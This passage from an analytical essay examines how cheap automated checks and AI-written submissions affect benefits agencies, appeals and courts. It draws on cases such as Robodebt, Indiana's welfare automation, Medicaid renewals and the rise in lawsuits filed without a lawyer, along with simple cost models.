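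The Dutch authority sent far fewer demands than Robodebt, but the default for a parent with an incomplete file was so harsh that a person reading the file could make things worse just by following the rule. Promising human review therefore does little good unless the reviewer has the power to decide that a missing receipt doesn't matter.

### Why few people appeal, and what that hides

Many agencies rely on appeals to find their mistakes. Robodebt is a good test of whether this works. After Glenn's report, the department wrote to 114,653 people with debts to tell them they could ask for a review. *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019), a follow-up by the next Ombudsman, reports that 4,857 of them got in touch and 707 asked for a review, about one in 160 of the people contacted.

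If three quarters of these debts relied on averaging, as in the first months, about 86,000 of the people who got the letter had a debt with no sound legal basis. Some people with the strongest complaints may have been off the mailing list because they had already been through a reassessment, and the letter did not mention averaging. Even so, an official who used the number of reviews to measure error would have concluded that more than 99% of the debts were correct.

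To ask for a review, people had to understand what the department had done, which the debt notices didn't explain. They also needed confidence, as well as old payslips from employers who might have closed or be unwilling to help. Unlike debtors, the department could order employers and banks to hand over records. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes this as reversing the burden of proof between a powerful agency and individual recipients. People who already struggle with money, illness or paperwork are the least able to meet that burden and may simply pay.

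The invented agency would have the same blind spot. If it demanded money from everyone in the unopened pile, 73% of the demands would be wrong. The share of all its decisions that it sees overturned is

share overturned = share wrong × share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If 2% of the 44,400 wronged people appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency overturns about 710 decisions, or 1.2%. The saving also depends on few people appealing. If all 44,400 appealed and each appeal took four hours, the appeals office would need about 178,000 hours, roughly seven times what the reviewers have in a year.

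Other measures have the same weakness. Manthorpe reports that the department reduced or cancelled about 16% of debts after the debtor got in touch before the 2017 changes, and about 8% afterwards. The changes probably helped, since the department began calling people before it raised a debt. But the figures cover only debtors who made contact, and a reassessment that still used averaged income could confirm a debt with no legal basis. The court rejected averaging seven months after Manthorpe's report.

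HMRC told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low in the child benefit scheme. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each, although the scheme had wrongly stopped payments to some 13,700 families. Early error counts can also mislead, and HMRC's first figure was low because most families hadn't yet had the chance to provide proof. HMRC said that about 15% of the cases were wrong at the end of October 2025, as the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports. By the end of December it had resumed payment in 17,048 cases, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, and in March it corrected this to the 13,700 above because of recording errors.

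Appeals can also succeed without changing the process. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly cancelled Robodebt debts because average income didn't prove what a person had earned. The department complied with each decision but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other debtors couldn't learn from them. When a woman named Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

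The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level decisions and not collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection. These measures would help people who appeal. An agency has to check some of its own decisions to find the errors that nobody appeals against. Glenn had suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of its debts, including those of people who never replied. At the invented agency, fully reviewing 200 randomly chosen demands would take 800 hours, and about 146 of them would be wrong.

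### When high cost protected people

For years, 280,000 Australians a year had income mismatches that nobody investigated, because an officer's time was expensive. Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani made a similar argument about the police in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). They estimated that secretly following a suspect by car costs about $275 an hour, because it takes a team of officers. A GPS tracker left on the car for four weeks costs about 36 cents an hour, less than 1/700 as much. The police used to follow only people they had strong reason to suspect, because they couldn't afford to follow anyone else. Cheap tracking removes that limit without any change in the law.

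Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb for American courts, that a new surveillance technique probably violates people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. They wrote after a Supreme Court case on GPS tracking in which Justice Samuel Alito observed that, before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones.

At the invented agency, the cost of screening a file fell 400-fold, but the full cost per file, including review, fell only from $36 to about $16, far short of the rule's tenfold drop. If the agency acts on flags without review, the cost falls from $36 to five cents, a 720-fold drop close to the one for GPS tracking. People therefore lose some protection when the agency starts using AI to screen, but they lose most of it when the agency skips review.

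Cost is a poor way to protect people, though. It shields those who were overpaid as well as those who weren't, and it gets weaker whenever an agency's budget grows. It may not protect people whom staff already distrust, since staff open their files first. A law requiring agencies to have evidence before demanding money would be fairer, but Australian law already based benefits on fortnightly income. When officers did the reviews, they usually got the fortnightly figures because their procedure required it. After the process stopped needing an officer, more than three years passed before a court ruled on whether the department could do without those figures.

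## Welfare eligibility when checks and applications both become cheap

Benefits agencies check whether people qualify when they apply, and most check again at regular renewals. Automation can make these checks cheaper for the agency and the forms easier for applicants. When checks are cheaper, an agency can ask more people for proof more often, and each time some people who still qualify lose their benefit because a form goes missing. Easier forms also bring in people who were already entitled to benefits but had never claimed them.

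### More checks, more missing forms

At a renewal, people usually have to report their income and household again and prove what they report. Suppose each renewal wrongly removes a share q of the people who still qualify, and the agency runs n renewals a year. If everyone faces the same risk each time and nobody gets back on, the share who lose the benefit within a year is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Renewals a year | Yearly loss if each renewal loses 1% | Yearly loss if each renewal loses 5% |
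|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 46.0% |

Real losses would grow more slowly, because the people most likely to miss a form drop out first. Many of them also reapply, which gives the agency more applications to process.

At five cents a check, the hypothetical agency could check all 1,000,000 people every month for $600,000 a year. If each check required an hour of paperwork from the claimant, claimants would spend 12 million hours a year on paperwork, 480 times the hours the agency's reviewers work.

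### Indiana's move from caseworkers to call centres

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and TANF (cash payments to poor families with children). The state wanted to reduce fraud, cut costs and make access easier. Previously, each caseworker had looked after a set of families and guided them through the forms. Under the new system, staff took tasks from a computerised queue, and callers spoke to a different person each time.

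*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes what followed, drawing on court documents and earlier research. Without a regular caseworker, people made more mistakes on their forms. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notices didn't explain what the mistake was. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. A single missing document could lead to a denial. Call-centre workers sometimes recommended denying people early to make their processing times look better. One woman lost her benefits because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had phoned to explain.

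The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before the state halted the expansion in January 2009. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in those counties with enrolment in the others, leaving out the two most populous. Enrolment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the rollout.

| | TANF | SNAP | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between renewals | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 months |
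| Change in enrolment after one year | −24% | −15% | −4% |
| Average change over three years among people who already had all three benefits | −11.5% | −4.2% | −0.02% |

The people in the last row had all three benefits, and they lost TANF far more often than Medicaid. Most of the difference must therefore come from what each programme requires of people, rather than from TANF recipients being poorer on average than Medicaid recipients, which might have made them cope worse with any new system. How often people have to meet those requirements is probably part of the reason. TANF recipients also have to report every change in income, while hospitals have a financial reason to help patients stay on Medicaid.

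Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and gave local offices their role back. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere, although the Medicaid estimates are less certain than those for the other two programmes.

### Monthly reports in Arkansas

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to make Medicaid depend on work. People aged 30 to 49 had to work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or qualify for an exemption, and report online every month. Anyone who failed to comply or report for three months in the same year lost coverage. By December the state had told nearly 17,000 people they had lost coverage. A federal judge stopped the policy the following spring.

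Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states by phone. In the age group Arkansas's policy covered, nearly 97% already met the requirement or should have been exempt. The state was asking for monthly reports to find the roughly three people in 100 who were neither. If all three lost coverage, along with 5% of the other 97 for failing to report, most of the people removed would have met the requirement or qualified for an exemption.

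Far more than 5% failed to report. Among people the state had told to report, only 49% did so regularly, and a third of those with coverage had heard nothing about the policy. The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that they believed they didn't meet the requirement. All 22 people who gave this reason did meet it, judging by their other answers, which suggests a problem that better reporting software wouldn't solve, though the number is small. Another 32% of those who didn't report had no internet access.

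The share of the age group without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. After allowing for trends in other age groups and states, Sommers and colleagues estimated that the policy raised the uninsured share by 7.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 13.6. They found no significant change in employment. Only 14% of the people they contacted completed the survey, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

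The Los Angeles Times' *Arkansas’ Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment* (2019) reports that Alex Azar, then US health secretary, told senators that only 1,452 of the 18,000 people who lost coverage had reapplied. Azar took this as a strong sign that the others had found jobs and insurance elsewhere. Some probably had, but the survey found no significant rise in employer insurance. People who think they no longer qualify are also unlikely to reapply, just as few Robodebt debtors asked for a review.

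### Medicaid renewals in 2023 and 2024

During the pandemic, a federal rule kept people on Medicaid even if their circumstances changed. When the rule ended in spring 2023, 94 million people were enrolled in Medicaid and the related children's programme, and states had to recheck them all. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) reports that by mid-2024 states had renewed more than 56 million people and removed more than 25 million. In 69% of the removals, the state cited paperwork or procedure and had not found the person ineligible.

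Fortune (2024) reported that the federal government had expected 15 million removals, nearly half of them procedural. That implies states would remove about 8 million people they had found ineligible, and they removed roughly that many. Procedural removals reached about 17 million instead of the expected 7 million, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

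Some of the 17 million no longer qualified and may have ignored the form because they had insurance through a new job. Others still qualified and came back. States removed 25 million people, but enrolment fell by only 13 million, partly because some people returned after a gap and new people joined. Everyone who returned had to apply again.

States could renew many people's Medicaid coverage without sending a form, by checking wage records and other data they already held. In 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, found that several states were running this check on whole households. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) explains that the entire household failed if one member did, even though every state covers children at higher family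 incomes than adults. Suppose two parents earn slightly too much to qualify themselves but not too much for their daughter. If the state checked each person, it would renew her automatically. If it checked the household, it would send the family a form, and she would lose her insurance if nobody returned it, even though the state already had the data to show that she qualified.

CMS wrote to all states on 30 August 2023, about five months after the renewals began, and thirty of them, counting Washington, D.C., reported the fault. Nearly 500,000 people were to get their coverage back, and the affected states had to pause procedural removals unless they could keep the fault from harming anyone else, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). A caseworker who misunderstood the rule would have made the mistake only in their own cases, but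 the software repeated it for every household in the state.

### Work requirements from January 2027

A 2025 law extends work requirements to most of the country. Adults who joined Medicaid through its expansion, nearly 20 million people as of last year, will have to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month unless they are exempt. States must enforce this from 1 January 2027 and will have to renew these adults' coverage twice a year instead of once. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

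Many states aren't ready for Medicaid's new work requirements. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that states are paying for computer upgrades and extra staff, and that a contractor considers some of them vulnerable because their systems are decades old. On 13 November the federal government offered states a delay. Through June 2027, states that accept it must still check who meets the requirement, but they needn't deny or end anyone's coverage over it. States have until 11 December to decide. About a dozen have said they will use the extra time, while Iowa started on 1 December without it. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the Medicaid changes.

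The delay could be very useful. A state that checks people without removing them can find out how often its system is wrong if it follows up a sample of those who fail. Some states have instead chosen to ask for more than the federal rules require. Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026) reports that at least six want documents immediately, although the rules let them take people's word for the first year. Indiana and New Hampshire plan to check every three months, according to NTD's *CMS Releases Medicaid Work Requirement Guidance for States*.

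Nebraska introduced its Medicaid work reporting requirement early, for new applicants in May 2026 and existing members in July. *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026), which is critical of the policy, reports that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or been unable to get it. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92% had failed to provide information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category the state hadn't explained, so the total effect could be much larger.

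Enrolment in food aid can fall quickly when an agency can't keep up. The same law tightened SNAP's work requirement, and the number of people on the programme fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than officials had forecast. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their own difficulties in introducing the new rules. Where benefits stop unless someone processes a form in time, a backlog saves the government money, so the problem doesn't show up in the budget. The same was true of Michigan's wrong fraud findings.

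### Who gives up when applying is difficult

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that making a benefit harder to claim can direct it to the people who need it most. Suppose a benefit is worth $600 a year and takes 12 hours to apply for. Someone who can earn $60 an hour would give up $720 in earnings to apply, so they won't. Someone who can earn $10 an hour would give up $120, so they will. The long application screens out the higher earner even if the agency can't tell how much either person could earn.

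Screening people this way also wastes 12 hours for everyone who does apply, and it depends on the form taking everyone about the same time. Someone earning $10 an hour who reads poorly and needs several trips to the office might spend 70 hours on it. Applying would then cost them $700 in time, and they would give up as well, despite being in greater need.

Economists have tested the argument on real benefits, with conflicting results. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits, by comparing areas that lost an office with areas that hadn't yet lost one. After a closure, fewer people applied, and the number who received benefits fell by a larger percentage. So the people who gave up were more likely than the average applicant to qualify, the opposite of what Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped for.

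Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo ran an experiment with older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but weren't claiming it. They randomly assigned people to receive a letter about the benefit, the letter and an offer of help applying, or nothing. The letter raised enrolment, and the offer of help raised it further. But the people who enrolled because of the letter or the help were better off and healthier on average than those who enrolled without either. The trouble of applying had been keeping out the less needy, as Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted.

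To explain both results, Wu and Meyer suggest that the effort of claiming a benefit drives away both people who need it too little to bother and people who can't cope with the paperwork. The first group is more common among new applicants, and the second among people renewing.

In Indiana's automated counties, people who joined SNAP had average incomes 8.9% lower than those who joined elsewhere, so the system had deterred better-off applicants. But people who left SNAP there also had incomes 7.9% lower than those who left elsewhere, and their disability rate was 5.1% higher, so renewals were removing people in greater need. A study of only the people still on SNAP would have found that the automated system slightly improved targeting.

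That improvement helped nobody, because the benefits some people lost did not go to poorer people. Even the "better-off" applicants had to have low incomes to qualify. If an agency wants to use hassle to screen people at all, Wu and Meyer's results suggest keeping it out of renewals, which cheap checks make more frequent.

AI tools that fill in forms reduce the work of applying for both kinds of people. Cutting 12 hours to one makes a $600 benefit worth claiming for the person earning $60 an hour. The tool could help the person who needed 70 hours even more, if they have it and can use it. Schmitz and colleagues note that the most capable AI agents cost money, so better-off people may gain first. Take-up could then rise mainly among the people who need the benefit least.

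Help with forms can't make up for a large increase in checks. Suppose an AI assistant cuts the share of eligible people who lose their benefit at each renewal from 5% to 1%, while the agency goes from yearly to monthly renewals. The share who lose their benefit over a year then rises from 5% to 11.4%.

### When everyone entitled to a benefit claims it

Higher take-up serves a benefit's purpose, but governments rarely budget enough for everyone who is entitled. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. That works as long as applying stays as difficult as it was.

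Suppose 1,250,000 people are entitled to the invented agency's benefit of $500 a month and 1,000,000 claim it, a take-up of 80%. The agency pays out $6 billion a year. If easier applications raised take-up to 90%, another 125,000 people would claim, adding $750 million a year. The agency's AI screening saved it $950,000, so even a small rise in take-up would add far more to its spending than the screening saved.

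The agency can't refuse these claims or treat them as fraud, because the claimants are legally entitled to the money. The government can find another $750 million or change the law. To keep spending at $6 billion, it would have to cut everyone's payment by 11%, from $500 to about $444 a month, or narrow eligibility. Either change would take a vote and could defeat the purpose of the benefit.

More frequent checks would achieve the same saving without a vote. If each check removed 1% of recipients, monthly checks would remove about 128,000 of the 1,125,000 recipients within a year, enough to cancel the whole increase. Some of them would be long-time recipients who were the least able to handle forms. An agency could cause this unintentionally, by introducing the checks to prevent fraud and seeing falling spending as proof that they work. But Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that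 some governments knowingly tolerate, or deliberately maintain, burdens that reduce take-up.

### Renewing and paying people without asking them

Automation can also reduce work for both the agency and the claimant. Of the people who kept Medicaid in the 2023–24 renewals, 61%, or about 34 million, did so through an automatic check. Even if each form had taken staff only ten minutes, processing forms for them would have taken 5.7 million hours.

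Robodebt also used data from another agency, but to accuse people, who then had to prove the data wrong. An automatic renewal uses data to confirm that someone still qualifies. If the records confirm it, the benefit continues. If they don't, the agency asks the person, and the main danger is what happens when the person doesn't answer.

Nebraska could often use wage data to check the work requirement without asking people for a form. Of the 2,449 people whom the state renewed because they worked or did another qualifying activity, 97% earned at least $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. The state didn't report how many it had checked automatically.

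States vary widely in how many renewals they automate. Tolbert and Corallo found that at least 90% of renewals were automatic in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island, and at most 11% in Pennsylvania and Texas. North Carolina removed fewer than 20% of the people it rechecked, and Texas removed more than half. These states also differ in other policies, and Pennsylvania, despite its low automation, wasn't among the five states that removed more than half. Still, a state can do much more than Texas did with the data it has. KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?* reports that the national share of automatic renewals rose from 57% to 68% in the seventh month of the unwinding, helped by federal enforcement against 29 states.

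The cases left for caseworkers will be harder on average, because wage records contain little information about people who work for themselves, are paid in cash or are too ill to work. A state that renews 90% of people automatically therefore can't cut its caseworkers by 90%. It could use the time it saves to give the others the kind of help that Indiana took away.

Agencies can also check eligibility less often. Since January 2024 states have had to keep children on Medicaid for 12 months at a time, and many are extending this to several years for young children. Tolbert and Corallo point out that this prevents gaps in coverage but also costs more, since some children stay on after their families stop qualifying. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how many eligible children a check would remove for each ineligible child it finds.

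An agency that already has enough information about someone can also skip the application. With the birth register, the family's income and a bank account number, it could start paying child benefit without waiting for a claim. Schmitz and colleagues list such "push" delivery among the ways to cope with rising demand, but warn that it can take years because it needs money up front, cooperation between agencies and often a change in the law.

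Paying automatically would also bring on the fiscal problem sooner, because nearly everyone in the records would receive the benefit at once. People missing from the records would get no payment and no notice that they had missed out. The agency would still have to accept their applications and offer help with the form, since they may have the most complicated lives.

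## When the people sending messages have the cheap tool

Claimants can use cheap AI as well as agencies. Someone who thinks the invented agency has treated them badly can describe the problem to a chatbot and have a formal complaint within minutes. Before, they had to find the right rule, work out what to ask for and write it all down, and many people decided that a grievance wasn't worth the evening. Friction, the time, money, knowledge or trouble it takes to submit something, therefore worked as a filter, sometimes by design and often by accident. In the simple model that economists use for benefit applications, a person sends a message if

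p × B > c

where p is the chance that the message succeeds, B what success is worth to the sender, and c what it costs to write and send. When c falls, people also send messages that have little chance of success or little to gain. E-mail spam is the extreme case, because sending one more message costs almost nothing.

### What a spam message has to earn

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often spam leads to a purchase. They got inside Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money. Over 26 days, almost 350 million altered messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth just over $2,700 in total (CircleID, 2008), or less than one attempt for every 12 million messages.

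Each purchase was worth about $96. Online pharmacies paid spammers a commission of 40 to 50%, so a sale earned the spammer at most about $48. The table shows how often a message must lead to a sale to cover its cost at that commission.

| Way of sending | Cost per million messages | Sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Printed letters, at the cheapest estimate | $250,000 | 1 in 192 |
| Spam through a commercial spam sender | $80 | 1 in 600,000 |
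| Spam at the sales rate measured on Storm | $3.84 | 1 in 12.5 million |

Anyone who paid $80 per million to send these messages would have spent $28,000 to earn about $1,350. The campaign would have been profitable only for someone who could send a million messages for less than $4, such as the people who controlled the hijacked computers. The result covers one network and one product, so other spam may have sold better.

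Recipients lost time worth far more than the spammers earned. According to Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008), fewer than a quarter of the messages reached people's mail programs. That is still up to 87 million messages. If each took two seconds to delete, recipients spent up to about 48,000 hours on messages that brought in $2,700.

AI was writing 51% of spam by April 2025, according to a Columbia University study cited in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. This probably added little to the volume, because spammers could already write one text and send it to millions of people. AI makes more difference to messages that people used to write individually. Narayanan also cites a Californian cybersecurity firm where AI cut the time to draft an e-mail to a potential customer from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

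Spam filters spared most readers the extra messages because filtering is automated too. If spam doubles, a mail provider needs more computing but no more staff. Kanich and colleagues point out that spammers responded to filters by sending even more. A spammer who loses three messages in four has to send four times as many to reach the same number of people. The filter can handle that increase too, because its capacity grows with the volume, unlike that of the agency's reviewers.

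Filters also make mistakes, but people can usually tolerate them. A friend whose message lands in the junk folder can call, and nobody is entitled to an answer to an advertisement. It would be much worse for a benefits agency to lose a genuine complaint this way, because the complainant might never learn that nobody had read it.

### Complaints that a person has to read

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of submissions, many of them AI-generated, and temporarily stopped accepting stories. A court or benefits agency usually can't do that. It has to deal with each submission, and often a member of staff has to read it.

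Suppose 14,000 people have a grievance against the invented agency, and a successful complaint is worth $200 to each of them. Writing a complaint by hand costs $100 in time and effort, so only people with more than a 50% chance of success write one. With AI it costs $5, so anyone with more than a 2.5% chance writes one.

| Strength of the complaint | People | Chance of success | Complaints at $100 each | Complaints at $5 each | Upheld at $5 each |
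|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Middling | 3,000 | 30% | 0 | 3,000 | 900 |
| Weak | 10,000 | 5% | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| All | 14,000 | | 1,000 | 14,000 | 2,200 |

The share of complaints that the agency upholds falls from 80% to 16%. If each complaint takes an hour, staff now work 6.4 hours for every one they uphold, up from 1.25. An official could fairly call this a flood of weak complaints, but 1,400 more people get a wrong put right, and they would have borne the loss themselves under the old arrangement.

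Real senders don't know their chances this precisely, and a chatbot may make them too optimistic. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (2026) reports that many people in Britain trust chatbots to write an irrefutable complaint, and forget that they may cite irrelevant or nonexistent sources. People who overestimate p will complain even when their real chance doesn't justify $5 of effort.

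AI also makes it easy to write at length. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages, according to Schmitz and colleagues. At two minutes a page, a judge would need more than three working weeks to read one.

### What the 84 flooding cases have in common

Schmitz and colleagues' collection is the broadest evidence of flooding so far. They used language models to search for affected public services in 12 countries, had a person check the results, and kept 84 of the 2,288 candidates. Submissions had become more numerous in 60% of these cases, longer or more complex in 90%, and both in half. Courts and other legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases, followed by complaints to regulators with ten and benefits with nine.

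Most of the senders seem to have been ordinary people acting in good faith. Exceptions include people in Brazil who applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised campaigns that filed large numbers of freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

Government officials attributed the change to AI in 69% of the cases, and only outside sources did in the rest. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and only 25 of their cases have volume figures. In some of those, volume started rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

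The 90% may also reflect what officials notice more than what people send. A long letter in a chatbot's style is easy to recognise, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or a machine filled it in, so the collection probably misses services where AI has only increased the number of ordinary forms. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain moderate so far, but more serious in a few services where a successful claim is worth a lot of money, such as courts and objections to property tax valuations.

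### Court claims since 2022

Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before, and largely attributed the increase to AI. In Britain, complaints to employment tribunals rose by 39% in the year to March 2026, and tribunals are now scheduling some hearings for 2029 (Freedman 2026, *Drowning in slop*, citing *The Economist*). Either increase would overwhelm an office at 80% utilisation, which has room for only 25% more work.

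The most detailed figures come from American federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation.

| Fiscal year | Cases without a lawyer on at least one side | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
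| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The growth came almost entirely from people who sued without a lawyer, not from people who defended themselves without one. Growth was strong in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases, which need specialists throughout, hardly changed. Making writing easier would produce this pattern.

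Each case also adds more entries to the docket, the court's list of every motion, response and order. In the second quarter of 2025, an average case without a lawyer produced 23.3 entries in its first six months, compared with 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court were up 158%. Entries also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. Lawyers use AI too, and if each side writes more because the other does, judges have more to read and neither side gains an advantage.

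Courts have so far finished these cases about as quickly as before, though only Congress can add federal judges and the judges may not use AI to draft opinions. It is unclear how they have managed this. They may have had time to spare, or they may be reading each document less closely, as the code reviewers did. Figures on how long cases take would not show such a change in reading.

Shah and Levy found little sign that the extra cases were weaker, contrary to the simple model's prediction. Among cases that ended within six months, judges dismissed 60% before capable AI arrived and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses for the side without a lawyer fell from 19% to 13%.

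A likely explanation is that the difficulty of suing used to vary far more from person to person than in the agency example. If schooling and free time determined who could write a legal complaint, making complaints easier to write would bring in people whose cases are as good as those of earlier plaintiffs. The outcomes are only a rough measure of quality, though, because they leave out slower cases, and a defendant may settle a weak claim because settling costs less than answering a stream of AI-written motions.

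### Why it is hard to show that AI caused the growth

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive because everyone gained access to the same AI models at the same time, leaving no comparison group. For more direct evidence, they ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

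Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that nobody had shown this detector to work on legal text, and that such tools tend to flag people whose first language isn't English. The detector wrongly flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which answers part of this objection because those were real legal documents. But the sample contained relatively few complaints by people without lawyers, who are most likely to suffer from such errors.

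The reply also offers other explanations, including that household debt has grown and people who fall behind on payments get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would mainly increase the number of defendants without lawyers, but that number fell slightly. Hardship could still stop plaintiffs from hiring lawyers, and cases without lawyers rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots.

Its political explanation is harder to dismiss. The largest yearly jump in filings came in 2025, when the federal government was dropping enforcement actions on behalf of consumers and had frozen new civil rights litigation. People who might once have relied on the government may have gone to court themselves. That change and AI both affected the whole country at once, so the rise in filings almost everywhere doesn't show how much each contributed.

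State courts, which hear most American lawsuits, have the same problem. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that their civil cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators don't know for certain whether AI caused the increase.

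Detecting AI in those courts is also difficult. In work from Stanford University, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, depending on its settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) explains that legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many standard passages, which give a detector less evidence to use.

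The Stanford researchers estimated how many new complaints resembled AI-written filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. For examples that were certainly AI-written, they used filings that judges had criticised for citing court cases that don't exist. The share of the Santa Clara complaints they examined that showed signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The share in San Francisco was also above a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, which notes that the figures exclude debt collection. The true share could be higher, because people who use AI carefully may write differently from those who submit invented cases.

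Even a perfect detector would show only who used AI, not which of them would have stayed out of court without it. If everyone in that third would have sued anyway, AI added no cases. To measure its effect on volume, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access to the tool.

### Cover letters after an AI writing tool

Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short online jobs, allows something close to that comparison, though for the quality of messages instead of their number. In April 2023 it gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job at one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million letters sent before and after the tool was introduced, and measured how well each matched the keywords in the job advertisement.

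Before the tool arrived, applicants whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored were about 17% more likely to get the job. Employers could reasonably take the effort of tailoring as a sign of ability or interest. The tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations in the letters written with it, and was most helpful to people who had written generic letters before.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private replies from the employer) weakened by 52%. The drop came within the first month, and employers who had hired recently reacted most. Only 17% of letters came from the tool, but employers couldn't tell which ones, so the link also weakened for people who had written their own. This part of the study compares the market before and after the launch, and GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the site's tool may not explain the whole drop.

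A small calculation shows how a signal can fade like this. Suppose 20% of applicants are seriously interested in a job, and 80% of them write a tailored letter, as do 10% of the others. The sender of a tailored letter then has a 67% chance of being serious. If AI raises the shares who send one to 95% and 80%, that chance falls to 23%, barely above the 20% for all applicants. The authorities in Takáts's model of money laundering reports are in the same position once banks report every transfer.

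Employers relied more on past work, which is harder to fake. The link between callbacks and a score based mainly on past work on the site rose by 22%. That may hurt newcomers, who have no history to show, though Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the launch, a result they consider preliminary.

The website already limited how many jobs people could bid for, from six a month on the free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan that included the tool. The letters still lost much of their value as a signal. Limits on bids can protect the reader's time, but they can't restore what readers used to learn from the effort put into a letter.

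Public bodies are in a harder position than employers. An official might once have taken a long, well-argued complaint that cited the rules as a sign that the sender had taken advice and had a real case, but now someone with no case can send the same letter. Employers could use an applicant's record instead. A complaints office shouldn't favour people who have complained successfully before, because the worst mistake may have happened to someone who has never complained. The office has to look at the facts of the case, which takes more time than judging the letter.

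### The people who could not complain before

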